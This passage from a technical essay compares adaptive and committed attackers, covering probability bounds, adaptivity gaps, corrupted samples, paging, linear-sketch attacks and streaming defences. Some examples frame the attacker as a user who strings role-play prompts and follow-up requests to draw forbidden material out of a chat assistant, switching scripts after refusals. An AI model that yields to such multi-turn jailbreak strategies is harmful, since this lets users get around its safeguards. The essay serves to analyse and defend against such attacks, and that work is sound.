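An attacker who knows these chances doesn't even save time by reacting. *Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2022) discusses a tester who incurs a cost for each test and stops at the first success. The tester minimizes the average total cost by running the tests in increasing order of cost divided by probability of success, which can be worked out beforehand. In the example above, with equal costs, starting with the 50% option takes 1.9 attempts on average, while the reverse order takes 2.62.

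The formula no longer applies when success takes several steps. Suppose an attacker can propose either of two role-plays to a chat assistant, which accepts each with probability 1/2. After the assistant accepts one, a follow-up request specific to that role-play obtains forbidden material with probability 1/2. All these chances are independent, and the attacker has three messages. A committed attacker can fit in only one role-play with its matching request, so V_C = 1/4. An adaptive attacker proposes the first role-play and sends the matching request if the assistant accepts. If the assistant refuses, the attacker uses the two remaining messages for the second role-play and its request. This succeeds with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. Here, the assistant's earlier response to a role-play changes the chance of a later failure.

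### A guarantee of no failure at all

Even when none of these conditions holds, a guarantee of zero against one attacker also holds against the other (V_A = 0 exactly when V_C = 0) if a run has finitely many turns and each response comes from a countable set. A countable set is one whose members can be listed, such as the set of all possible texts.

V_C is above 0 exactly when V_A is. If V_C is above 0, so is V_A, because V_C ≤ V_A. Conversely, suppose that V_A is above 0, so that some strategy makes the system fail with positive probability. The strategy can produce only countably many transcripts, so at least one of them, (x_1, y_1, …, x_T, y_T), must occur together with a failure with some positive probability p. Otherwise the total probability of failure would be zero. A committed attacker can send x_1, …, x_T as a fixed script. The system then receives the same inputs as in that transcript,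 so with probability at least p it gives the same responses and fails. Hence V_C is also above 0.

A proof that an assistant can never print a certain code therefore needs to cover only fixed sequences of messages. The proof might rely on a filter that deletes the code from every reply. Such a proof is seldom possible for a language model alone, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

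The result applies only when the probability is exactly zero. In the example of the excluded strings, a committed adversary succeeded less than once in 10^15 runs, while an adaptive one always succeeded. Sending thousands of scripts without causing a failure does not show that V_C is zero.

Both technical assumptions are necessary. A system could draw a random real number between 0 and 1, print it to infinitely many decimal places, and fail if the attacker repeats it. An attacker who fixes a number in advance matches it with probability zero, but one who reads the system's number first always wins. The same happens if the system prints one random digit per turn forever and fails only if the attacker repeats every digit. Digital systems with a limit on the number of turns satisfy both assumptions.

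### Corrupted samples

Statistics has an equivalence theorem that covers a very wide range of problems, but it equates a different pair of attackers. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, by Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant, considers an algorithm that analyses a sample of n data points when an attacker can corrupt, say, 10% of the data. The adaptive attacker reads the sample and then changes up to 10% of the points. The oblivious attacker can only change the distribution, by at most 10%, before the n points are drawn independently from it.

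Against a particular algorithm, the adaptive attacker can be much stronger than the oblivious one. Suppose the algorithm receives 100 tosses of a fair coin and outputs "yes" if the number of heads is even. The adaptive attacker counts the heads and flips one toss if the count is odd, so the output is always "yes". The oblivious attacker can only bias the coin to 60:40, which leaves the chance of an even number almost exactly 50%.

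Blanc and Valiant remove the difference by changing the algorithm. The new version collects a larger sample of m points, which the attacker can corrupt, and then runs the original algorithm on n points chosen from it at random. In the coin example, the adaptive attacker can still alter a tenth of the tosses but doesn't know which 100 the algorithm will use, so it can no longer control whether the number of heads among them is even.

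The theorem compares the original algorithm under oblivious attack with the new version under adaptive attack. For any yes-or-no question about the output, the highest probability of "yes" that the attacker can achieve differs by at most ε between the two, provided that m is of the order of

n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴,

where d is the number of values that a single point can have after corruption. If the attacker can only delete points, for example, d is 2, because each point either stays or goes. The result covers altered, added and deleted points as well as false labels. It does not make V_C and V_A equal for the original algorithm. It makes V_A of the new algorithm nearly equal to V_C of the old one.

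Blanc and colleagues had earlier proved that committed and adaptive attackers are equivalent when they attack by adding points. They had also shown that if any modified algorithm achieves such an equivalence, random subsampling does too, with up to nine times the error. They had not yet proved that subsampling always works.

The hard part of the proof is to show that an adaptive attacker gains almost nothing once the algorithm subsamples. Some adaptive attacks cannot be imitated by any single oblivious attack. Suppose the attacker may change half of a set of fair coin tosses. An adaptive attacker can flip whichever side is rarer, so that all the tosses show heads or all show tails, with equal probability. Under an oblivious attack, the tosses are independent draws from one distribution, so they either sometimes disagree or show the same predetermined side every time. Choosing between two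 oblivious attacks, "always heads" and "always tails", with equal probability reproduces the adaptive attack. Such a mixture is enough for the proof, because at least one of its attacks must do at least as well as the average.

To construct such a mixture in general, Blanc and Valiant reveal k randomly chosen points of the corrupted sample and treat each possible outcome as a separate case. The pinning lemma implies that, within a typical case, the points in a small random subset of the rest are nearly independent, as they would be under an oblivious attack. The distribution in each case must also stay within the oblivious attacker's budget, which is harder to ensure when there are more cases. Near-independence requires k to be on the order of n² ln d / ε², and staying within the budget requires m to be on the order of n² k ln d / ε². Substituting the first expression into the second gives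 the n⁴ in the theorem.

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable. Suppose a distribution is uniform over an unknown part of a list of M items, and the task is to estimate that part's size. Blanc and Valiant prove that about √M samples are enough against oblivious deletions, but that adaptive deletions require about M, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a list of a million items, that is roughly a thousand samples versus a million. Repeated items make it possible to estimate the size from a small sample, but an attacker who can see the sample can delete the repeats.

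With infinitely many possible data values, even an unlimited sample may not make the two attackers equally strong. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves that some classes of distributions can be learned when an attacker adds points obliviously but not when it adds them adaptively. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, because d can be infinite in this setting.

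The theorem doesn't carry over to conversations. It relies on the algorithm ignoring most of the data at random after the attacker has finished, and a chat assistant can't ignore most of a user's messages and still be useful. The statistical attacker also never sees which data points the algorithm randomly chose, only the data itself, whereas a chat assistant's replies can reveal its random choices while the attacker still has messages left to send.

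Blanc and Valiant cover one attacker who acts in sequence. In the malicious noise model, points arrive one at a time, and the attacker sometimes gets to replace one, knowing the earlier points but not the later ones. They show that this attacker is also equivalent to the oblivious one, but it reacts only to the data, not to the algorithm's output.

### A winning script may be hard to find

When V_C = V_A, some fixed script does as well as any strategy (or, with infinitely many possible inputs, some scripts come arbitrarily close). The attacker may still have to find such a script, and feedback can make the search far easier.

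A deterministic maze has 20 doors in a row. At each door, the player chooses left or right, and a wrong choice ends the session. The correct list of 20 choices always wins, so V_C = V_A = 100%. Suppose the player doesn't know the list but can start as many sessions as they like. If they see which door stopped them, each lost session reveals at least one more correct choice, so they win by the 21st session. If they learn only at the end whether they got through, they may have to try all 2^20 lists (more than a million).

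The same effect explains why attackers in the experiments by Jain, Hartmann and Li who could see their earlier attempts did better than those who couldn't. Both groups could have sent the most effective input every time, but they had to find it first, and seeing the earlier responses helped.

Hellerstein and colleagues measure this kind of advantage as the ratio between the average costs of the best fixed order of tests and the best adaptive one. In one of their examples, n tests are divided into about √n equal groups, and each test is positive with probability 1/2. The tester wants to know whether any group is entirely positive. An adaptive tester can abandon a group at its first negative result, which takes two tests on average. A tester with a fixed order cannot skip ahead. With 100 groups of 100 tests, the adaptive tester needs about 200 tests, while the fixed-order tester needs around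 700 for a roughly even chance of finishing. The ratio grows like log n in this example and can be as large as the order of n/log n for more complicated questions. Both testers always reach the correct answer.

Having the source code doesn't always make the search feasible either. A deterministic program might fail only when it receives a text whose cryptographic hash equals a certain number. If such a text exists, V_C is 100%, even if nobody has the computing power to find it. But once somebody publishes a winning script for a deterministic system, anyone can use it without searching.

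## Bounding how much an adaptive attacker can gain

When none of these conditions holds, an adaptive attacker may do better than a committed one. Its advantage still has a general limit, which depends on how many different input sequences its strategy can produce. This limit gives a useful guarantee for some systems but is too loose to help for others, and the true gap then depends on the problem.

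### Counting the input sequences

Let N be the largest number of different input sequences that a single strategy can produce, depending on the responses it receives. Then

V_A ≤ N · V_C.

To prove this, suppose the system makes all its random draws before the run and keeps them hidden, which doesn't change any probability. Let s_1, …, s_N be the sequences that a strategy σ might send, and consider the runs in which σ sends s_1 and the system fails. With the same draws, the system would also fail against a committed attacker who sends s_1 regardless, because it would receive the same inputs. These runs therefore have total probability at most V_C. The same bound holds for every other sequence, and σ sends exactly one sequence in each run, so the system fails against σ with probability at most N · V_C.

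The bound also sets a minimum for V_C. A committed attacker can pick one of the N sequences at random, which has a 1/N chance of being the one σ would have sent, so V_C is at least V_A/N. For example, if an attack switches between eight scripts and wins half its sessions, at least one of those scripts wins at least one session in 16 when the attacker commits to it in advance.

To estimate N, suppose the attacker can distinguish m responses at each turn. The first input is the same in every run. Each later input can depend on the responses before it, and the last response arrives too late to influence anything. Over T turns there are thus T − 1 useful responses, and

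N ≤ m^(T−1).

The random-digit system attains this bound. It has m = 10 and T = 2, so N = 10, and V_A = 100% is ten times V_C = 10%. Longer versions attain it too. Suppose the system prints a new random digit after each input and fails only if the attacker repeats each digit on the next turn. Then V_C = 10^−(T−1) and V_A = 100%, so no smaller function of m and T can replace m^(T−1) for all systems.

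The bound is useful when the attacker receives few signals and V_C is tiny. Suppose a system answers each of 11 inputs with "accepted" or "rejected", and a proof shows that V_C = 10^−9. Then N ≤ 2^10 = 1,024, so V_A is at most about one in a million.

This calculation has to include everything the attacker can observe. If the attacker can also sort the response times into four groups, m rises from 2 to 8 and N rises to 8^10, or about a billion. The bound on V_A is then above 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound also requires a proof of V_C, since testing could hardly establish a failure rate of one in a billion for a single script, let alone for all of them.

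Free text usually makes the bound uninformative for the same reason. A real chat assistant has far more than 1,000 possible replies at each turn, but even with only 1,000, 11 turns would allow up to 10^30 input sequences, so V_C would have to be below 10^−30 for the bound to be informative.

A narrower class of attackers may have a much smaller N. Suppose an attacker follows one script of 20 messages until the first refusal and then switches to a fallback script that depends only on when the refusal came. The attacker can send at most 20 different sequences, one for a refusal at each of the first 19 turns and one for no refusal before the last message. Such attackers succeed with probability at most 20 · V_C, however varied the assistant's wording is, but this guarantee doesn't cover attackers who react to anything other than the timing of the first refusal.

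The gap can be zero even when the bound is vacuous. In the birthday example, the attacker can distinguish 365 responses at each of 23 turns, but V_A = V_C because the responses contain nothing useful. Finding the true gap requires working out what the attacker learns from the responses and how much that helps.

### Paging

A computer keeps k pages of data in a small, fast cache and the rest in slower memory. A request for a page that isn't in the cache causes a *page fault*, and the computer must load that page and evict another. A paging algorithm decides which page to evict without knowing later requests. Its competitive ratio compares its number of faults with the adversary's on the same requests.

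Suppose the cache holds 100 pages and the program uses 101. An adaptive attacker can always request the one missing page, so every request causes a fault. Someone who knew all the requests beforehand could evict the page whose next request is furthest away. The 99 pages kept at each fault would then all be requested before the evicted one, so at most one request in 100 would cause a fault. The ratio of the first fault count to the second is therefore at least 100.

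If the algorithm is deterministic, a committed attacker can work out the same requests as an adaptive one from the algorithm's description. Albers credits Sleator and Tarjan with proving that no deterministic algorithm achieves a ratio below k, and that two simple ones, LRU and FIFO, achieve exactly k. LRU evicts the page that has gone longest without a request, and FIFO evicts the page that has been in the cache longest.

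Random evictions make the missing page hard for a committed attacker to predict. The best achievable ratio then falls to the harmonic number

H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k,

which is about 5.19 for k = 100. To see why it can't be lower, suppose the attacker writes a list of requests beforehand, each chosen uniformly from the 101 pages. Whatever the algorithm does, each request has a 1/101 chance of being for the missing page. Divide the list into phases, each ending just before the 101st different page appears. A phase contains 101 · H_100 requests on average, or about 524, so the algorithm has about 5.19 faults per phase. With full knowledge of the list, one fault per phase is enough, because the evicted page can be the one that isn't needed until the next phase.

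The Marking algorithm comes close to this limit. It marks each page when the program requests it and, on a fault, evicts a random unmarked page. If a fault occurs when every page in the cache is marked, it first erases all the marks. Its ratio against a committed attacker is at most 2H_k, and more complicated algorithms achieve H_k.

An even simpler algorithm, RANDOM, evicts a page chosen uniformly at random from the cache. Ben-David and colleagues report that its competitive ratio against an adaptive attacker is k if the attacker must serve its own requests online, and k · H_k if it can wait until the end to serve them.

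The higher figure also follows from the example with 101 pages. The attacker always requests the page that RANDOM has just evicted, which is equally likely to be any of the 100 pages that were in the cache. Covering all the pages takes 100 · H_100 requests on average, or about 519. RANDOM faults on every one, while the attacker needs only one fault when it serves the phase afterwards.

| Algorithm | Adversary | Ratio for a cache of 100 pages |
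|---|---|---|
| LRU or FIFO | Committed or adaptive | 100 |
| Best randomized algorithm | Committed | 5.19 |
| Marking | Committed | At most 10.4 |
| Best randomized algorithm, including RANDOM | Adaptive online | 100 |
| RANDOM | Adaptive offline | About 519 |

The figures of 5.19 and 100 for the best randomized algorithms come from different algorithms, so dividing them doesn't give the gap for any single system. Marking allows a direct comparison. Its ratio is at most 10.4 against committed attackers and at least 100 against adaptive ones, so reacting helps the attacker by a factor of at least 9.6. RANDOM also does worse than LRU against an adaptive offline attacker, so adding randomness can weaken a system against an attacker who sees the outcomes.

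The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a failure. In Chen and colleagues' two-page cache, a committed attacker forces n misses in a row with probability 2^−n, while an adaptive attacker always forces them. This gap, a factor of 2^n, equals the counting bound because the adaptive attacker sees one of two pages before each of its n requests.

If the measure is instead the average number of misses, an adaptive attacker gains only a factor of 1.5 over a committed one in the same cache. A committed attacker can alternate between the two pages. After a hit, the next request always misses. After a miss, the cache keeps one of the two pages at random, so the next request misses half the time. In the long run, two thirds of the requests miss, which is the most that any fixed sequence can achieve. An adaptive attacker makes every request miss.

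### Linear sketches

A *linear sketch* compresses a long list of numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_n), into r numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries. The weights form a matrix A with r rows, usually chosen at random, and the system stores only the product Ax. If an entry of x changes, the system can update the sketch without storing x, which makes sketches useful for large streams of data.

A common task is to estimate the norm of x, which is the square root of x_1² + … + x_n². If a sketch has fewer rows than x has entries, some vectors with different norms have the same sketch. For example, a sketch that stores only x_1 − x_2 gives 0 for both (0, 0) and (5, 5), although their norms are 0 and about 7.1. A committed attacker who doesn't know A is unlikely to pick such vectors, but an adaptive attacker can learn about A from the system's answers.

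In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) give a general four-step attack on linear sketches. The system only has to answer "short" if the input's norm is at most 1 and "long" if it is at least B, and either answer is acceptable in between. The attacker sees these answers but not the matrix A or the sketches.

1. The attacker sends many random vectors, with their typical length chosen so that the answers vary. The sketch captures only the part of each vector that lies in the *row space* of A, the set of directions that its rows span.
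2. The attacker keeps the vectors that the system called "long". On average, these lie slightly more in the row space than the others, because the system can't measure anything outside it.
3. The attacker computes the direction that these vectors have most in common. Each vector reveals very little, but together they give a direction that lies almost entirely in the row space.
4. The attacker repeats this process to find further directions until it knows all but a few dimensions of the row space. Vectors that avoid the known directions are nearly invisible to the sketch, so a long vector can pass for a short one.

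The attack uses a number of queries polynomial in r and B, and it works even if the sketch has almost as many rows as x has entries. Unlimited computing power doesn't protect the system, because the sketch doesn't contain the missing information. The feedback can be accidental. In one of Hardt and Woodruff's examples, a grocer uses a sketch to find the best-selling products and adjusts the stock accordingly, which affects later sales.

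More recent work nearly settles how many queries an attacker needs. For a fixed relative accuracy, the number of committed queries that standard random sketches can answer grows exponentially with r. The best known defences handle about r² adaptive queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) proves that no fixed matrix can do substantially better if n is more than 40 times r. The paper's attack needs on the order of r² log r queries to produce a batch in which nearly half the answers are wrong.

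Cohen and Stemmer's result covers systems that know the matrix, the attacker's algorithm, the full history and the distribution of the next query, and that can change their randomized answering rule after every query. When answering, the system lacks only the new vector itself, of which it sees just the sketch.

Each of the attacker's queries combines random noise with a signal that determines whether the vector is long or short. If the system answers accurately, the attacker can use correlations between its answers and the noise to learn how the sketch distinguishes long vectors from short ones, then reshape the noise to hide the signal in the sketch. An attack can't force much more than half the answers to be wrong, because a system could flip a coin for each answer, which would reveal nothing and make half its answers wrong.

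Demanding more accuracy from the system helps the attacker. To cause relative errors of order α, the attack needs about r + α²r² queries, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With r = 10,000, it needs on the order of 100 million queries for constant α, but only on the order of 10,000 for errors of around 1%. These figures leave out constant factors, which may be large.

Here the counting bound gives a weaker but still useful guarantee, covering a number of adaptive queries proportional to r, while defences designed for the problem reach about r². If each answer is "short" or "long", T queries allow at most N = 2^(T−1) input sequences. Since V_C falls exponentially with r, the product N · V_C stays small as long as T is below some constant multiple of r.

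### A search that is cheap until the attacker reacts

An adaptive attacker can also slow a system down without causing errors. In the excluded-strings problem described earlier, an algorithm that reused one random string failed against such an attacker. It could avoid this by picking a new string after each update, but Beimel and colleagues define a version in which every new string requires a lot of computation.

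In this version, the algorithm must output a string x that isn't on the excluded list, together with H(x), where H is a function that takes time to compute. Against committed updates, the algorithm can still reuse one random string, so it computes H only once. An adaptive attacker forces it to compute H on a new string after every update.

This takes a lot of computation only if there is no shortcut for computing many values of H together. Beimel and colleagues therefore assume that the computation needed for ℓ values grows in proportion to ℓ, which they call a *direct-sum* assumption. This assumption holds if H is modelled as a *random oracle*, a completely random function that an algorithm can learn only by looking up its values one at a time. In practice, a cryptographic hash function would replace the random oracle, so the result relies on an unproven assumption about such functions.

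The simple version has a loophole, because the algorithm could compute many values before the first update arrives. Beimel and colleagues close it with a more complicated problem. For any constant c > 1, they construct a version that takes on the order of n steps per update against committed attackers but at least on the order of n^c against adaptive ones, even after 2^(n/2) steps of preparation. For c = 3, increasing n tenfold multiplies the number of steps per update by about 10 in the committed case and by at least about 1,000 in the adaptive case.

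Many algorithms for graphs that change over time use the same trick as the fast solution. They commit to a random edge or starting point and do slow work only when an update deletes it. An adaptive attacker can force that work every time by deleting whatever the algorithm chose. Beimel and colleagues' result does not rule out fast algorithms for these problems that work in another way.

They also prove a smaller gap for estimating an average. The data lie in boxes that take a long time to open, and the algorithm must answer each query by estimating what share of the boxes have some property. For committed queries, it can open a small random sample and reuse it. An adaptive attacker can learn from the answers which boxes are in the sample and ask about properties for which the sample is unrepresentative, so the algorithm has to open a constant fraction of all the boxes. Over about n² updates,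 the total time is at most on the order of n^6 for committed queries and at least on the order of n^7 against an adaptive attacker.

### Probing problems with a small gap

In *stochastic probing*, reacting to earlier results often improves the outcome by at most a small constant factor. The person choosing the inputs probes items to collect as much value as possible. Each item is "active" with a known probability, and only active items have value. Probing an item reveals whether it is active, and a constraint limits which items the person can probe. The adaptivity gap is the best average value of any adaptive strategy divided by the best average value of any committed one.

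*Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla, 2016) gives the example of a marketer with a list of email addresses, some of which are no longer in use. Suppose Ann has two addresses, each with a 50% chance of working, Bob has one with a 40% chance, and the marketer can write to two addresses. The best fixed choice is one address for each person, which reaches 0.9 people on average. An adaptive marketer writes to Ann first, then to Bob if the message arrives or to Ann's other address if it doesn't. This reaches 0.95 people on average, a gain of less than 6%.

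Gupta and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 3 for a wide class of such problems. Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019) improved the bound to 2 in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* and showed that no smaller constant works for the whole class. Their theorem requires three assumptions.

- The items are independent, so probing one gives no information about whether another is active.
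- The value is *monotone* and *submodular*. Adding an active item never lowers the total, and the amount it adds can only shrink as the collection grows.
- The constraint is *prefix-closed*, which means that the prober may stop early in any permitted series of probes.

The proof turns the best adaptive strategy into a committed one. The committed prober first simulates the adaptive strategy, drawing a made-up result for each probe, and lists the items probed in the simulation. It then probes the items on that list for real. The constraint permits this list because the adaptive strategy could have probed the same items in the same order.

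The proof compares both strategies with an imaginary prober who gets credit for both the made-up and the real result of every item on the list. This prober's total is at least the adaptive strategy's value, since the made-up results alone are distributed like an adaptive run. By submodularity, the two results for each item together add at most the sum of what each would add alone. Each alone adds the same amount on average, because the two are independent draws with the same probabilities and neither affects how the prober reached the item. The imaginary prober's total is therefore at most twice what the real results add to the combined collection. The real results add at least as much to the committed prober's smaller collection, so the adaptive value is at most twice the committed value.

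Diminishing returns and independence together keep the gap small. A probe may show that some other item is no longer worth much, as when the first message reaches Ann, but it can't reveal where the valuable items are. The random-digit system lacks independence because its ten possible second inputs are like ten items of which exactly one is active, and the printed digit reveals which one.

In Bradac and colleagues' worst case, the items form columns, and each item is active with a small probability ε. Only one active item per column counts, and later columns are worth less. The longer the prober stays in one column, the further along the next available column is. An adaptive prober moves on as soon as it finds an active item and collects 2 − ε on average. A committed prober has to decide beforehand how long to stay in each column and can collect only 1, so the gap is 1.99 when ε = 1%.

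If the constraint is a limit on the number of probes, the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. *Submodular Dominance and Applications* (2022) attributes this bound to Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, who proved it for all *matroid* constraints, a class that includes such limits. The 2022 paper extends the bound to some other constraints.

These results can support a security guarantee if the problem satisfies their assumptions. Suppose an attacker tests accounts, each of which has a weak password independently of the others, and the damage is the number of different customers exposed. If no committed attacker can expose more than three customers on average, no adaptive attacker can expose more than six on average. This bound does not limit the probability of a particular disaster.

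With other measures of value, the gap can grow with the size of the problem. *Submodular Norms with Applications To Online Facility Location and Stochastic Probing* (2023) considers items that yield varying amounts, which a norm combines into one value. The paper shows that the gap is at most 2 for the submodular norms it defines. Its bound for symmetric norms, which ignore the order of the amounts, grows like log n for n items.

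Gupta and colleagues give an example with a tree in which every branching point has k branches and every path is k branches long. Each branch is active with probability 1/k, and the value is the largest number of active branches on any one path from the root. The prober may test only branches that touch a single path from the root. An adaptive prober tests the k branches at the root, follows an active one if it finds any, and repeats this at each level. For k = 10, it averages about 6.5, while no committed prober can average more than 2. Diminishing returns fail here because a branch low in the tree is worth more once the prober has found active branches above it. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs problems in which one constraint limits which items can be probed and another limits which of them count. The gap between adaptive and committed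 probers in these problems is at least on the order of (log n / log log n)².

If the value is all-or-nothing, the gap can be exponential. In another of Gupta and colleagues' examples, there are k types of item, with k items of each type, and every item is active with probability 1/2. The prober has 4k probes and wins only by finding at least one active item of every type. The best committed plan probes four items of each type and succeeds with probability (15/16)^k. An adaptive prober moves to the next type as soon as it finds an active item, so it needs about two probes per type.

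With 100 types, the committed plan succeeds about 0.16% of the time, while the adaptive prober almost always succeeds. The items are still independent, but they have no value until they cover every type. An attack that fails if any of its steps fails has the same structure, so the factor of 2 does not apply to it.

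## Making a guarantee hold against adaptive attackers

A designer who has a bound on V_C but needs one on V_A can prove a stronger result about the same system, or change the system so that the proof for committed adversaries also holds for adaptive ones. The six main ways to do this each have a drawback, such as a harder proof, more memory, worse performance or longer keys.

### Bounding failure after every history

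The most direct method limits the chance of failure at each turn, whatever has happened before. Suppose that after every prefix the system can produce without having failed, and for every next input, the system fails at that turn with probability at most p. Then

V_A ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^T.

To prove this, take any strategy σ and let s_t be the probability that the system survives the first t turns against it. After any prefix, the assumption covers whatever input σ picks next, so the system survives that turn with probability at least 1 − p. Averaging over the prefixes that σ might meet gives s_t ≥ (1 − p) · s_{t−1}. Since s_0 = 1, the system survives all T turns with probability at least (1 − p)^T.

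With p = 0.1%, the bound is about 2% for 20 turns but 63% for 1,000 turns. To keep it below 1% for 1,000 turns, p has to be about 1 in 100,000. Unlike Maurer's theorem, this bound allows the chance of failure to vary with the earlier responses, as long as it never exceeds p. Certificates for controllers and learned policies often rely on a bound of this type.

However, the worst history determines p, even if it is rare. Suppose an assistant gives a garbled reply in one session in 1,000 and then always fails at the next message. The smallest valid p is 100%, so the bound is useless. The designer can treat such histories separately. If no adaptive strategy reaches one of them with probability above q, and p is valid for all the others, then V_A ≤ q + 1 − (1 − p)^T. The proof of q must cover adaptive attackers because they may be able to provoke the garbled reply.

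A failure probability calculated for fixed scripts can't be used as p. In the random-digit system, no script causes a failure at turn 1, and the best script causes one at turn 2 with probability 10%. Putting p = 10% into the formula gives 19%, but V_A is 100%. The 10% is an average over ten histories, and after the history in which the system printed 7, the input 7 always causes a failure. The smallest valid p is therefore 100%.

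The same mistake is easy to make with test results. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 fixed conversations of 20 messages each and finds 200 failures, or one per 1,000 messages. With p = 0.1%, the formula gives a bound of 2% per conversation. But if all 200 failures occurred among the 2,000 messages that followed an apology from the assistant, the failure rate after an apology was 10%, and the most effective message at that point may cause failures even more often. Calculating p by dividing failures by total messages is therefore a sign that someone has misapplied the method.

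### Fresh randomness for every answer

Suppose failure at each turn depends only on the current input and on a random draw the system makes after receiving it. Earlier responses then contain no information about that draw, so a given input has the same chance of failure after every history. The every-history bound therefore applies, with p equal to the highest failure probability of any single input. In the digit example, p is 10% if the system draws its digit after the attacker has chosen the input.

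Many systems can't start afresh at each turn because their answers depend on everything they have received. A *streaming algorithm*, for example, processes a long series of updates with far less memory than it would need to store them. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes an internet provider that uses one to detect suspicious traffic. When the provider blocks an address or reroutes packets, attackers change their traffic in response, so later updates depend on the algorithm's earlier answers.

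A simple solution, described in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), is to answer each query with a different copy of the algorithm. A system that has to answer m queries runs m independent copies and sends every update to all of them. Before the 50th answer, the attacker has seen answers only from the first 49 copies, which reveal nothing about the random draws of the 50th. The updates up to that point are therefore independent of those draws, so a guarantee for committed streams applies to that copy.

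Using a separate copy for each of m queries multiplies the memory by m, whereas against a committed attacker a single copy can usually answer all m with memory that grows only like log m. The copies all have to run from the beginning, because the system hasn't stored the stream and can't replay it for a new copy later. A system that stores its current data can start new copies when it needs them, which takes time instead of memory.

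Fresh random draws don't help if the system keeps the results of old ones. Suppose a program keeps each number it receives with probability 10%, independently, and estimates the median from the kept numbers. An attacker who sees which numbers are kept starts in the middle of the permitted range, then always sends a number larger than every kept number and smaller than every discarded one. Every kept number is therefore smaller than every discarded number. After 1,000 numbers, the kept ones are roughly the 100 smallest, so the estimated median lies near the 5th percentile of all the numbers sent.

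Woodruff and Zhou use this kind of attack to show how feedback can bias a sample. The attack requires a huge range of possible values, because the attacker must always find another number between the kept and the discarded ones. With a limited range, a somewhat larger sample can restore the guarantee. A language model has a similar weakness because, although it samples each word with fresh randomness, its earlier replies remain in its input and any secret in its instructions stays the same for the whole session.

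### Changing the published answer rarely

A system can often use far fewer copies if it hides small changes in its answer. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) defines the *flip number*, λ, as the largest number of times the true answer can change by more than a chosen percentage during a stream.

For example, a count of different visitors to a website can never fall if nobody deletes a visit. As it rises from one to a million, it can grow by 10% at most about 145 times, even if the site receives many millions of visits. Their first method, *sketch switching*, uses this limit to keep the published answer within a relative error α. It works as follows.

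1. The system starts λ independent copies and sends every update to all of them. One copy is active, and the attacker sees none of the copies' own estimates.
2. After each update, the system compares the published answer with the active copy's estimate. If they differ by less than about α/2, it leaves the published answer unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it publishes the active copy's estimate, retires that copy and makes the next one active.

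The proof concerns what an attacker does while the published answer stays the same. For a given strategy, the updates up to the last change, followed by those the attacker would send if the answer never changed again, form a fixed sequence that doesn't depend on the active copy's random draws. A guarantee for committed streams therefore ensures that the active copy is accurate on this sequence. The timing of the next change reveals something about the active copy, but the system retires that copy when the change occurs.

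Each copy has to be more accurate and more reliable than the whole system. The proof uses copies with an error of at most α/8 and counts changes of that size. For α = 10%, this raises the limit in the visitor example from 145 to about 1,100 copies. If the whole system may fail with probability δ, each copy may fail with probability at most δ/λ.

For counting distinct items, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues reduce the memory overhead to a factor on the order of (1/α) log(1/α) compared with the best algorithm for committed streams. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 23 when α = 10%. A deterministic algorithm would need memory proportional to the number of possible items.

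Their other method, *computation paths*, uses only one copy and the N · V_C bound. If the published answer changes rarely, the attacker can see only a limited number of answer sequences. In a stream of a million updates with 100 changes and a million possible answers, there are at most about 10^1,200 such sequences. A single copy is enough if its failure probability on any fixed stream is 10^1,200 times smaller than the target. Many streaming algorithms can achieve this because their memory grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability. For a target of 1%, the part of the memory that depends on this probability grows by a factor of about 600.

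Both methods fail if the answer changes more often than the designer assumed. An attacker who can also delete items can switch the true count between 0 and 1 by repeatedly inserting and deleting a single item. Each switch uses up a copy, so a system with 1,000 copies runs out after 1,000 switches. The methods also fail if a log, a debugging page or an extra decimal place reveals the active copy's estimate before the published answer changes.

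### Hiding each copy in a crowd

Hassidim and colleagues reduce the number of copies further by combining their estimates instead of publishing one copy's estimate at a time. They use *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. A mechanism M is differentially private if, for any two databases S and S′ that differ in one entry and for any set of outcomes E,

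Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ′,

where ε and δ′ are small. With ε = 0.01 and a negligible δ′, changing one person's record raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 1%. Here, each "record" is the random string that one copy of the algorithm uses. The method protects those strings rather than the data in the stream.

After each update, the system counts how many copies disagree with the published answer, adds random noise to that count, and compares the result with a noisy threshold near half the number of copies. If the noisy count is below the threshold, the published answer stays the same; if it is above, the system publishes an approximate median of the copies' estimates, chosen with some randomness. A long series of results below the threshold causes no more privacy loss than a short one, so the total loss depends on how often the answer changes.

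The proof uses the fact that privacy limits overfitting. The attacker chooses the stream using only private outputs, so it can't tailor the stream much to the random strings in use. On any fixed stream, a new copy is accurate with probability at least 90%. The privacy theorem then implies that, with high probability, at least 80% of the copies in use are accurate on the attacker's stream. The median of all the copies' answers is therefore accurate too, even if its rank is slightly off.

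The privacy loss from λ changes grows only like √λ, because the random errors partly cancel. The number of copies the privacy method needs therefore grows like √λ times logarithmic factors, whereas sketch switching needs λ copies. If a stream's answer changes 10,000 times, sketch switching needs 10,000 copies. The number for the privacy method scales with √10,000 = 100, but the constants are large. One step of the proof alone requires about 100,000 copies if the allowed failure probability is 1%.

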